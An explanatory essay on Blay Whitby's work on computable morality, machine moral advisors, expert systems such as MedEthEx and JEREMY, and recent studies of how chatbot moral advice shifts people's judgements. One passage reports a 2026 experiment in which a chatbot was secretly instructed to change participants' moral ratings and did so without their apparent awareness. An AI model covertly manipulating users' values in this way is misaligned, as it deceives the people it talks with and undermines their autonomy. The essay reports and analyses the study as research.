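# Blay Whitby on computable morality and machines as moral advisors

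## Whitby's work and the debate over ethical machines

Blay Whitby is a philosopher at the University of Sussex who has written about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1980s. Much of his writing concerns the duties of the people who build AI systems. His paper "Computing machinery and morality" (published online in 2007 and in print in 2008) and his book chapter "On Computable Morality" (2011) discuss machines as moral advisors, systems that tell a person what would be right to do but leave the decision to that person.

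The publication list on the University of Sussex's *Blay Whitby* page starts with a 1988 handbook of professional conduct for AI. In a research statement for the university, Whitby says he hopes people who work on computers and AI will behave more professionally and responsibly, and that the use of AI in morality interests him both technically and philosophically. According to the *Biography* on his website, he has advised Britain's All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI and the Royal Academy of Engineering, and has served the European Commission as an ethics expert. He has also sat on the ethics committee of BCS, the British professional body for computing.

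### The handbook and the Turing test

*Artificial Intelligence: A Handbook of Professionalism* came out when British AI researchers were still arguing about weapons funding. In 1985 they had to decide whether to take part in the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, which many of them thought could not work. Ennals recalls in *Book Reviews* that some people used talk of professional ethics as a smokescreen to avoid thinking about their own actions, while others believed professionals had duties in addition to those of any citizen.

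Ennals had published a partisan book on that controversy and found Whitby's "more detached, tentative and philosophical". He admired its range of questions and Whitby's calm handling of them. But he thought the word "handbook" misleading, because Whitby worked through no hard cases. He proposed some for a future edition: who is to blame when a medical advice program is defective, or what to do about a financial institution that makes vast profits by switching off the part of a program that explains its reasoning to ordinary users. Ennals was a campaigner and wanted more engagement than Whitby offered, but his complaint is fair, since engineers presumably buy a handbook of professionalism to help them make decisions.

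In *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* (1997), Whitby restated an argument he had made in the handbook in 1988, that programs which imitate human performance were unlikely to lead to profitable or safe applications. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in a 1950 paper, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden participants and tries to tell the machine from the human. Whitby thought the test a poor guide for research because it is all or nothing, so a researcher cannot tell what partial success would look like, and because it does not show how to succeed.

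Whitby compared AI with flight. The Wright brothers succeeded through careful experiment and an understanding of aerodynamics, while direct imitation of birds achieved little. Nobody has built a practical aircraft that flaps its wings, and aviation has not needed one. On this view, AI researchers who copy people are building an "intellectual statue" when the world needs "intellectual tools".

Whitby also predicted that probably no machine would ever succeed in Turing's game, partly because there would be little use for one. This prediction has held up poorly, since conversational systems trained on human writing are now the most familiar kind of AI. A person who asks a machine for moral advice today is therefore likely to be asking a kind of system that Whitby thought would have little use.

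The more durable part of the essay is its reading of Turing's aims. Whitby takes the 1950 paper to be mainly about human attitudes, including how people would react to a machine that did well in the game and what they would then be willing to call it. He points out that "intelligent" is more than a technical label, since people feel obliged to behave in certain ways towards things they consider intelligent. "Computing machinery and morality" echoes Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" in both title and approach. In the abstract, which PhilPeople's *Blay Whitby* page reproduces, Whitby sets aside several entangled moral questions and asks instead under what circumstances, if any, people would accept a moral judgement from a machine.

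### Injury, rights and unseen machines

In *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence* (1996), Whitby moved from the profession to the law and the public. The publisher announced the book with several questions, including who is responsible if a computer "suggests a course of action which results in injury or damage". The word "suggests" is important because it makes responsibility harder to assign. When a crane drops its load, investigators look at the crane, its maker and its driver. When a doctor gives a treatment that a program recommended, the doctor made the decision but relied on something a programmer wrote, perhaps using knowledge from a specialist who never met the patient, so each of them can blame another.

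Another question is whether a computer that really embodied intelligence could count as a person and so have legal rights. This bears on the first question because legal persons usually have duties as well as rights. If the law treated a computer as a person, the people behind it could shift blame onto it. Whitby wrote a chapter on the potential moral duties and rights of "intelligent artifacts", with duties placed before rights in the title.

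In the abstract of *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, Whitby explains why so few people had been discussing these issues. Earlier technologies were noisy, grand and spectacular, while computer technology is "largely silent and unseen", under the bonnet of a car or inside a washing machine. People argue about what they notice, so the less tangible effects are neglected, and he thought this especially true of anything involving AI. He also believed that many people should join the discussion, because almost everybody makes some decisions that shape how technology affects human lives. His explanation fits machine advice well. If an official turns down a benefit claim after consulting a program, the claimant sees the official and the letter, but may never learn that a program was involved.

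Two consecutive chapters, about 25 pages of a short book, deal with the computer representation of moral reasoning and its implications. Whitby was therefore working on computable morality, the idea that a computer could produce correct moral judgements by following a procedure, at least a decade before the paper through which the idea is now better known. Other chapters were older still. "Ethical AI" shares its title with a short viewpoint article from 1991, and the chapter on the Turing test shares its title with the essay that began as a paper for a 1990 colloquium.

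After 2000 he wrote more about robots and the people who live with them, including work on the abuse of artificial agents (2008), robot nannies (2010) and robot lovers (2011). He also wrote a beginner's guide to AI. PhilPeople also lists two papers with Joel Parthemore, from 2013 and 2014, on what it would take for an artefact to be a moral agent, meaning a being that people can appropriately hold responsible for its actions, and "Principles of Robotics" (2017), which he wrote with thirteen others.

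### How an expert system gives advice

In the 1980s, a computer that gave advice was usually running an expert system. To make one, engineers interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor or a benefits lawyer, and wrote down what the specialist knew as rules of the form "if this holds, then conclude that". A serious system might have hundreds of rules. The program consisted mainly of these rules and an "inference engine" that applied them to a case.

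Suppose the subject is a disability benefit. The user enters the facts: the claimant cannot walk fifty metres and has been in that state for a year. The engine looks for a rule whose conditions those facts satisfy and finds one: if a person cannot walk fifty metres, that person has a severe mobility problem. It adds the conclusion to the facts and searches again. Now another rule applies, which grants the benefit to anyone who has had a severe mobility problem for more than six months, and the program recommends payment. (The rules here are invented, but the mechanism is the standard one.)

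Because somebody wrote every rule, the program can print the chain of rules behind its conclusion, and a user who doubts the advice can find the step that looks wrong. Ennals worried that firms would switch off this explanation facility. Whitby remarks in the 2011 chapter that conventional rule-based systems may be more predictable than other AI technologies, and he offers this as an example of how the choice of technique can affect whether a machine should give moral advice at all. Predictable advice can still be bad, because a system with a mistaken rule makes the same mistake every time, and in a case its designers never imagined it gives either no advice or irrelevant advice.

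When Whitby wrote the 2008 paper, people were already trying to use such decision aids where moral judgement is needed. He mentions systems that advise on patient care and entitlement to social benefits, and one type that gives ethical advice to medical professionals.

### Machine ethics

The 2011 chapter appeared in a volume edited by Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson define machine ethics as giving machines ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving ethical dilemmas, so that they can act responsibly through their own decisions. They contrast it with ethics for people who use machines, in which the machine is a tool and people are always responsible for making sure that nobody uses it badly.

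They use vacuum cleaners as an example. A person steers an ordinary one around the room, while a robotic one moves by itself. They argue that once a machine works without constant steering, its owner can no longer prevent each bad action, so the safeguards have to be in the machine. This is fairly easy for a cash dispenser, because its designers can list in advance everything it might do, but a robot that looks after an elderly person will meet situations that nobody listed.

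The Andersons describe a promotional video of a very simple robot that only sets and gives reminders. The robot asks a woman to show it her empty pillbox and lectures her on taking her medication, while a relative watches over the internet, apparently without her knowledge. When she has guests and tells it to go away, it replies, "You don't love me anymore." The example works well because giving reminders is about as modest as a robot's task can be, yet the video still raises problems of paternalism, privacy and deception. It is weaker evidence that the robot needs ethics of its own, since more thoughtful designers could have removed all three problems by applying ordinary human ethics to the product.

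James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, supplied terms for this difference. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) calls a machine an implicit ethical agent if its designers have built ethical considerations into it, usually for safety or security. Examples include an aircraft's ground-proximity warning and a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what somebody should do, including when principles conflict. The Andersons' volume compares such an agent to a chess program, which represents the position, identifies the legal moves and rates them. An explicit ethical agent would represent a situation, identify the possible actions and rate them by some ethical theory.

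Moor distinguishes both from full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, who also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. He thinks research can go ahead without settling whether a machine could ever have these. The Andersons mention that a neural network that has learned ethical behaviour from examples is hard to classify, because it seems to fall somewhere between an implicit and an explicit agent.

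A moral advisor is hard to place in this debate. If it rates actions by ethical principles, it functions as an explicit ethical agent, and Moor says he means to include advisors in that category. But it only gives an answer, and a person decides whether to act on it. The ethics of machine users therefore also applies, as does the question in Whitby's 1996 book of who is responsible when a suggestion turns out badly.

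### Why begin with an advisor?

Susan Anderson's ultimate goal was an autonomous machine guided by ethical principles, but at a 2005 symposium of the American AI society AAAI, she argued for building an advisor first. In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, she gives four practical reasons. Builders can restrict an advisor to one group of users and a few circumstances, as she and her colleagues did with a program for health care workers. The user can supply facts that a machine would struggle to gather. The public would probably accept an advisor more easily, since people would still make the decisions. Where ethicists disagree, an advisor can hand the case back to the user, whereas an autonomous machine would have to freeze or choose arbitrarily.

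The point about gathering facts seems the most solid of these. The one about public acceptance is a reasonable guess, of the sort that Whitby's question about people was meant to examine. Anderson doesn't discuss a drawback of handing back the disputed cases. People mostly want advice when a case is hard, and this advisor would help least with those cases.

Anderson thought a further reason was better than these four. To apply an ethical theory, an agent has to consider everyone whose interests matter, including itself if it has moral standing. An autonomous machine would therefore need to know whether to count its own interests or always defer to those who have moral standing. She expected this question to be very hard to settle. The builders of an advisor can postpone it, because the machine is not a party to the human dilemmas it advises on.

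The argument works within limits. The builders of an advisor still have to decide who else counts. Anderson assumes an advisor that either handles only dilemmas among humans or gives weight only to humans, on the ground that including animals would go beyond universally accepted moral theory. A vegetarian might reply that the builders of such an advisor have already taken a side. Anderson's practical case also depends on the human user really making the decisions. If a tired nurse follows every recommendation, the machine's own standing still does not enter the calculation, but it is hard to see how the nurse is making the ethical decisions.

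Not everyone who built advisors saw them as a first step. Anderson mentions a program by Bruce McLaren that tells the user about the ethical dimensions of a dilemma without giving a verdict. Anderson and Anderson report that McLaren and some other contributors to the 2011 volume are uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions at all. They might well want to go no further than machines that inform human beings.

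### Three questions

Anderson's argument appeared as *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007), in the same volume of *AI & Society* as Whitby's paper. Whitby's 2011 chapter is in the part of the Andersons' book on unresolved issues. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Introduction*, note that several authors in that part doubt that machines can make ethical decisions. Drew McDermott, for example, takes the typical ethical dilemma to be a case of temptation, in which a person knows what is right but wants to do something else, and he thinks this is virtually impossible to automate. Whatever its merits against autonomous machines, this objection has little force against a machine advisor, which can say what is right without being tempted.

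Whitby says the use of machines to give moral advice, and even to make moral decisions, "is now under way", and he opens by asking whether humanity is "ready or willing" to accept it. He then separates the question of whether a computer can work out moral judgements worth having ("Can it be done and, if so, how?") from the question of whether anybody should build or use such a machine ("Should it be done?"). He also asks whether anyone ought to control or ban the research.

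He accepts that the last two questions overlap, but answering any one of the three does not settle the others. People might happily accept worthless advice, or ignore good advice because it came from a machine. A machine could also be both competent and trusted and still be the wrong thing to consult. Moor gives the example of a robot that might be perfectly able to decide what someone should have for her next meal, though she would probably, and justifiably, prefer to decide for herself.

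## When would people accept a moral judgement from a machine?

In *Computing Machinery and Morality*, Whitby (2007) begins by noting that AI already supports human decisions in financial services, engineering and management. Developers have also tried to introduce it where moral judgement plays a more obvious part, as in the medical and benefits systems already mentioned. To untangle the moral questions this raises, Whitby asks under what circumstances, if any, people would accept a machine's moral judgement. He argues that they would in some circumstances, and that this creates urgent practical moral problems.

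The words "if any" make a positive answer easy to defend, since one kind of circumstance is enough. But the problem would not be urgent if only a few enthusiasts accepted a machine's verdict on trivial matters, so the argument depends on acceptance being common, or about to become common, in places where it matters. Whitby's examples of patients and benefit claimants help the argument, because these people can rarely choose another provider.

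### Turing's substitution

Whitby's replacement follows Turing's example. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" and immediately criticised it. If the answer depended on how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", a Gallup poll could settle it, which he thought absurd. He therefore replaced the question with the closely related one of whether a computer could do well in the imitation game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he considered the original question "too meaningless" to deserve discussion.

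Whitby does not call the moral questions meaningless, and he returns to them at the end of his argument as urgent practical problems. His replacement question is therefore more a first step than a substitute. It lets him show that there is reason to worry before anyone has agreed on what a machine would need to understand ethics. It is also much closer to a poll than Turing's question was, because it is about what people would accept.

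Whitby borrowed from Turing's paper although he had called its most famous idea, the Turing test, a blind alley. In his account, the test inspired everyone until 1966, distracted AI researchers until 1973, and after that distracted mainly philosophers. He objected to reading it as an operational definition of intelligence, under which whatever passes the test counts as intelligent. He points out that Turing always wrote of a "game" and that commentators renamed it a test. Opinion has since moved toward his view. Communications of the ACM's *Why It’s Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports that experts who gathered for the test's 75th anniversary called it a poor measure of today's AI. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes a continuing dispute over whether language models have passed the test and what passing would show about their intelligence.

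Whitby keeps Turing's interest in human attitudes, although he admits that in his first paragraph Turing rejects sampling attitudes as a way to find out whether machines can think.

Whitby had earlier said that work like ELIZA, a 1966 conversational program that fooled some of the people who typed to it, was research into how to produce certain illusions in human beings. The same criticism would apply to his own question about moral judgements if anyone treated acceptance as a test of moral competence, because a machine whose moral verdicts people accept might also be good only at producing an illusion. In the abstract of a 2013 paper, reproduced on PhilPeople, he and Parthemore decline to use a "Moral Turing Test" as a litmus test for moral agency.

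### Following advice and being right to follow it

In a note to "Computing machinery and morality", Whitby grants that real people rarely make free and rational decisions about which moral judgements to accept, because authority, social expectations and religion limit their choices. He sets this aside because he thinks starting with it would obscure the argument. In another note he insists that although computers currently make such decisions, this does not show that the practice is desirable. He also warns that computers only appear to be free of prejudice.

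"Accepting" a machine's moral judgement can mean following its advice, which can be observed. It can also mean being justified in following it, which depends on whether the advice is good and whether people have reason to think so.

In an invented example, a woman claims benefits for an illness that comes and goes. On most days she can walk fifty metres, but on bad days she cannot leave her flat. The program's rule tests only whether the claimant can walk fifty metres. She answers yes on the form, the program recommends refusal, and an official reads the recommendation and signs it.

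The official has followed the program's advice. Suppose an inspector finds that officials in this office sign 98 of every 100 recommendations. The program then in effect decides who gets the money, and one badly worded rule could cost many people their income. This makes the matter urgent, but it does not show that the refusal was fair. The officials may sign because they have forty files to finish, or because a manager wants an explanation whenever they disagree with the program.

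Whether the official was justified depends on other facts, such as how often the program has been right about illnesses that fluctuate, and whether the official could have noticed that the rule doesn't account for bad days. Even an official with good reason to rely on a program with an excellent record can refuse this woman money that she ought to have. It might also be right to follow a program that everybody in the office ignores.

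The official may also take the recommendation as a finding about the regulations and never think of it as moral. Whitby's phrase "accept a moral judgement" fits best when people recognise the judgement as moral, but some of the practical danger arises in offices where nobody does.

Whitby's argument seems to need both meanings of "accept". Free and rational people accept a judgement only when they have good reasons, so his idealised acceptance is close to justified acceptance. The urgent problems, however, come from what real officials and patients do. If careful people would sometimes accept a machine's verdict, hurried people would plausibly do so more often. But even if many hurried people obey a machine, that does not show that careful people would.

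### What people say about machine advisors

In 2018 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people objected to machines making moral decisions, even when the machine made the same decision as a human. Ethical Systems' *The Case Against A.I. Controlling Our Moral Compass* recounts that giving the machine an expressive voice and having it claim to feel emotion did not make people more accepting. People slightly preferred an expert machine to an average doctor, and some were willing to let machines advise a human who would decide. Bigman and Gray measured whether people approved of machines making decisions, not whether they would follow a machine's advice, and their subjects answered years before most people had talked to a chatbot.

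Some distrust of machine moral advisors remains. A University of Kent summary of work by Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) reports that people trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones even when both gave the same advice. They also trusted advisors less when they gave utilitarian advice, such as harming some people for the greater good, and they expected AI to give more of it. These findings concern trust, and they show that the distrust cannot be due only to the content of the advice, since the content was the same.

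In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked a representative sample of 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations by humans and by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, without telling them the source. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better than the humans'.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) made a harder comparison in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. They compared GPT-4o, a later model, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate. Nuance was the only quality on which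 the two did not differ significantly. The study measured perceived expertise, and readers can admire advice without following it, or admire it because it is well written. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be cautious about such results because the column's dilemmas are so difficult.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, help to explain how people can distrust machine advisors and still like their advice. They used twenty dilemmas from the same column, all published after GPT-4's release, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies so that it could match his style. They divided 642 people into three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas, and chose to get advice from an AI such as ChatGPT rather than a human expert in 27.4% of cases. The second read both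 pieces of advice with the sources named, and preferred the AI's in 46.8%. The third read both without being told the sources, and preferred the AI's in 53.7%.

Meincke and colleagues admit that part of the jump from 27 to 47 per cent may come from a change in the wording of the question, rather than from people changing their minds once they see good advice. People who had not seen the advice said whom they would prefer to hear from, while the others said which advice was more useful to the reader. The comparison between named and hidden sources does not have this problem, so its seven-point gap is a better measure of how much people mark down identical advice because a machine wrote it. The gap is smaller than one might expect from the older research.

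Nobody in this experiment had to act on the advice, so it does not measure whether people follow it. An earlier pilot has some bearing on whether they would be justified in doing so. It included a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethical decisions, as well as 100 members of the public and 69 business students. The experts who compared the two pieces of advice chose the AI's in 55.5% of cases, a lead too small to be statistically significant with so few people. If it is reasonable to follow Appiah's advice on such dilemmas, this is some reason to think that following GPT-4's was about as reasonable. But the panel was small and judged single answers to dilemmas written for a newspaper.

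### What people do with the advice

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl came closer to measuring whether people follow a machine's moral advice. In December 2022, two weeks after its release, they asked ChatGPT several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers were for the sacrifice and some were against it. They kept three of each and showed each subject one of them, together with a version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger into its path.

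Some subjects read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral advisor. In both versions of the dilemma, people's judgements shifted towards the advice they had read, and in the bridge case the advice reversed the majority view. Knowing that the source was a chatbot made almost no difference. Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but only 67% thought the same of the other participants.

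Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the advisor and the advice. They announced this rule in advance, and it makes sense for a study of how people respond to a source they know about. However, those who remembered the advice had probably read it more carefully than the rest, so the effect may be weaker among people who only skim it.

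Even so, the experiment distinguishes unusually well between following advice and being justified in following it. ChatGPT's advice on the same dilemma depended on accidents of wording, and its two opposing answers cannot both be right. The subjects who followed it therefore relied on a source that gave others the opposite verdict. Some of them may have found a good argument in the answer and judged it on its merits. But then they should have been able to say that it had changed their minds, and most of them denied this.

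Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found something similar in two studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert advice, although it had less influence on decisions that rested on negative emotions. People who worried more about making wrong decisions were more easily influenced by both experts and AI, regardless of how much they trusted AI. If that holds more widely, surveys of trust are a poor guide to what people will do when given advice.

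In his 2011 chapter, Whitby wrote that it was unclear how people would react to machine advice once they became more aware of it, or how it would affect "human moral beliefs and behavior". Two studies from April 2026 examined the effect on beliefs. For the larger study, *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One used deontological reasoning, in which some moral rules hold whatever the consequences, and the other used utilitarian reasoning, which aims for the greatest overall welfare.

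In Lyu and colleagues' first experiment, 124 participants judged twenty moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with a chatbot that argued for either deontology or utilitarianism, then judged it again alone. After two more weeks they judged the same dilemmas again, also alone. The researchers used a standard method to estimate how strongly each person leaned towards each theory. Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it had argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Straight after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological leaning and by 0.98 in utilitarian leaning. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73.

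The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that had no chatbot. Everyone was also asked about eleven new policies that the chatbots had not discussed, on matters such as abortion, vaccination and gun ownership. The rise in deontological leaning was associated with less willingness to vote for each policy, while the rise in utilitarian leaning had no clear effect on any. Lyu and colleagues had expected this, because people who are anxious not to do wrong often prefer to leave things as they are.

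Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. This may be too strong, because the participants judged the same twenty dilemmas each time and could have remembered the verdicts they reached with the chatbot's help. The policy results are some evidence against that explanation, though several of the effects were close to zero. At the least, people kept to the chatbot's position after they stopped using it. The two chatbots pushed people in opposite directions, and the experiment cannot show which group ended up with better judgements.

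The smaller study raises a problem for Whitby's picture of free and rational acceptance. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above five, and for strictness if the rating was below five.

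Forty-seven people came back about two weeks later. When the chatbot had argued for leniency, their average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. The chatbot had also argued for strictness with 26 people, whose average rating in that case rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and was 4.7 at the follow-up. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations.

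Since the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, some of the change might have happened anyway, because extreme answers ordinarily drift towards the average. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that exclude this, but a chatbot that sometimes pushed the other way would have been a better check. They also infer that participants did not notice the persuasion, because participants rated both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, as nobody seems to have asked participants outright whether they noticed.

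If Teng and colleagues are right, their participants came to share a machine's moral view without deciding to accept it. They would have followed the machine only in a weak sense, well short of what Whitby had in mind. Yet this may be worse for his practical conclusion than open acceptance. An official who knowingly signs a program's recommendation can at least reconsider it, whereas these participants would not have known there was anything to reconsider.

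### When would following the advice be justified?

A reliable advisor should at least give the same answer to the same question. ChatGPT failed that test in 2022, and later models have only partly improved. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which four models judged the same moral conflicts with changes to how the story was told and how the question was put. Their verdicts mostly stayed the same after superficial changes but were highly sensitive to point of view. This is a serious fault in an advisor, because people who ask for moral advice usually tell the story from their own side. The benefit claimant and the official might each describe the case honestly and get different verdicts.

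*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes a machine that would deserve more trust. It is based on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's judge, the machine would take the user's own moral principles into account, so Giubilini and Savulescu think it would respect and even strengthen the user's autonomy. This is closer to Whitby's free and rational acceptance than anything in the experiments. But such an advisor can be only as good as the user's principles, and it could consistently give wrong advice.

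Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, would reject even an advisor that met this description. According to Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability*, he holds that people can often take an expert's word on a theoretical matter, but should rely on someone's ethical advice only if that person meets further requirements. He thinks the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it, and machines have not lived a life.

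This objection is strongest when people take a verdict on trust. If the program in the benefits office prints only the word "refuse", the official can rely only on the program's authority, and Sparrow gives a reason to doubt that it has any in moral matters. If it prints the rule about walking fifty metres, the official can see that the rule doesn't account for bad days and can judge it regardless of who or what applied it.

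## Can a moral judgement be computed?

Whitby asks whether machines can give moral advice and whether they should, and the two questions are easy to confuse. Someone who dislikes the idea may conclude that it cannot work, and an engineer who gets it to work may assume that this settles whether to sell it. Yet the questions do overlap, and Whitby's remark about the predictability of rule-based systems suggests how. Suppose two programs give equally good advice on average, but a hospital can find out beforehand where one of them will go wrong. The way that program works gives the hospital a moral reason to prefer it.

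The title of "On Computable Morality" recalls Turing's 1936 paper "On Computable Numbers", which described computation as an abstract machine manipulating symbols by fixed rules. Some moral judgements are trivially computable in that sense, because a programmer can store any finite list of cases and their verdicts for the machine to look up. Getting correct verdicts in cases not on the list is much harder.

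### Moral arithmetic

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes two attempts to compute moral judgements. The first, a program called JEREMY, applies hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone equally. For each action, the user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure it would bring each person, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely this is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total.

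In an invented case, a manager wonders whether to warn a worker about a possible redundancy. The warning would very likely upset the worker somewhat (−1 × 0.8), but it might please the worker's partner, who could then make plans (1 × 0.5), so the total is −0.3. If the manager keeps quiet, the worker may be very upset later (−2 × 0.5), but the manager will very likely be somewhat relieved (1 × 0.8), so the total is −0.2. JEREMY recommends silence because it has the higher total. Many people would think this advice wrong even though the arithmetic is right, because it depends on the manager's relief at avoiding an awkward conversation.

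Anderson and colleagues want an ethical theory to be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They think the theory JEREMY uses fails only the last requirement, because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. JEREMY therefore shows that a machine can produce a moral verdict, but not that the verdict is correct.

### A principle from four cases

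For their second program, MedEthEx, the team drew on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, any of which a stronger duty can override. Ross gave no method beyond intuition for settling conflicts between duties, and they worried that people would rationalise whatever they felt like doing. The team hoped a computer could find a method by generalising from cases on which ethicists agree.

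They chose one dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The health worker has three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a score for each duty, from +2 for satisfying it fully to −2 for violating it seriously. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not.

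Only 18 cases are possible, because there are three levels of harm at stake, three levels of benefit, and a refusal that either is or is not fully autonomous. The team trained the program on four of these cases. In each cell below, the first number is for trying again and the second is for accepting the refusal.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Right answer |
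|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2 / −2 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +2 | Accept |
| A drug that would ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0 / 0 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Try again |
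| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because he has resigned himself to being an outcast | 0 / 0 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +1 | Try again |

The program subtracts the wrong action's numbers from the right action's. For the religious patient, this gives −4 for avoiding harm, −4 for doing good and +3 for autonomy. The program then uses inductive logic programming to search for if-then rules that cover all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, which are the same four cases with the actions swapped. It found four rules, each setting a minimum for the three differences. One makes an action preferable whenever it is ahead by at least 3 on autonomy, regardless of the other duties. Another makes an action preferable if it is ahead by at least 1 on avoiding harm and no more than 2 behind on autonomy.

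Under the combined rules, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a serious violation of the duty to do good. In the 18 cases, the worker would accept all nine fully autonomous refusals and two of the other nine, and challenge the remaining seven.

A simpler method would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the scores. Anderson and colleagues say that such weights cannot express how the duties are related, and their training cases prove it. Let the weights for autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good be *a*, *h* and *g*, all positive. The antibiotic case requires 3*a* to be greater than 4*h* + 4*g*. The chemotherapy case requires 2*h* + 2*g* to be greater than 2*a*, so 4*h* + 4*g* must be greater than 4*a*. Together they require 3*a* to be greater than 4*a*, which is impossible. In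 this dilemma a fully autonomous refusal is respected whatever the harm, but a slightly less autonomous one is overridden to prevent a small amount of harm.

Anderson and Anderson report in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* that the principle gave the right answer in the 14 cases the program had not seen, and they believe nobody had stated the principle before. The result is real but small, because an ethicist could have filled in all 18 answers in an afternoon. The four training cases also come from four different parts of the table, and the antibiotic case alone produces the rule that determines the answer in half the cases.

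One of the unseen cases also shows how much the program depends on its user's judgement. A patient refuses, on religious grounds, an antibiotic that would probably prevent some fairly mild complications. Accepting the refusal scores +2 for autonomy and −1 for each of the other duties, while trying again to persuade the patient scores −1 for autonomy and +1 for each of the others. The program recommends accepting because it scores 3 points higher on autonomy. If the user had entered +1 for autonomy instead of +2, the program would have recommended trying again.

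To choose between those two numbers, someone has to decide whether the refusal is fully autonomous. The team's criteria require the patient to understand the situation and be free enough of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fears. Two nurses would get opposite advice if only one of them considered a religious ban on medicine an irrational fear. MedEthEx helps by asking questions that draw on ethicists' knowledge, but the nurse still has to answer them. In this example, the nurse therefore makes most of the moral judgement before the program computes anything.

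### Facts, values and consensus

David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals pass from what *is* the case to what people *ought* to do without explaining the step. Someone could use this complaint to argue that a computer cannot derive a moral judgement, because it has only facts to work with and no conclusion about what anybody ought to do follows from facts alone.

The premise about the computer is the weak one. The builders of MedEthEx gave it cases together with the right answers, and the principle it extracted is about what a health worker *should* do. Getting from that principle to "try again" is ordinary deduction. A critic could rightly object that the training data record only that ethicists agree, and that the builders added an unstated premise that health workers should do what ethicists agree on. But a human doctor also has to get a moral premise from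 somewhere, so the gap between "is" and "ought" is no reason to trust people's moral reasoning and reject a machine's.

G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), which Whitby cites in the 2011 chapter, is the source of a separate objection. Moore thought nobody could define goodness in other terms, and called attempts to equate it with something like pleasure the "naturalistic fallacy". If "good" meant "pleasant", it would be pointless to ask whether a pleasant thing is good, yet people can sensibly ask this. Applied to machines, the argument is that a program has to replace goodness with some measurable property. On this argument, the program is computing something other than goodness, because people can always sensibly ask whether a thing with that property is good.

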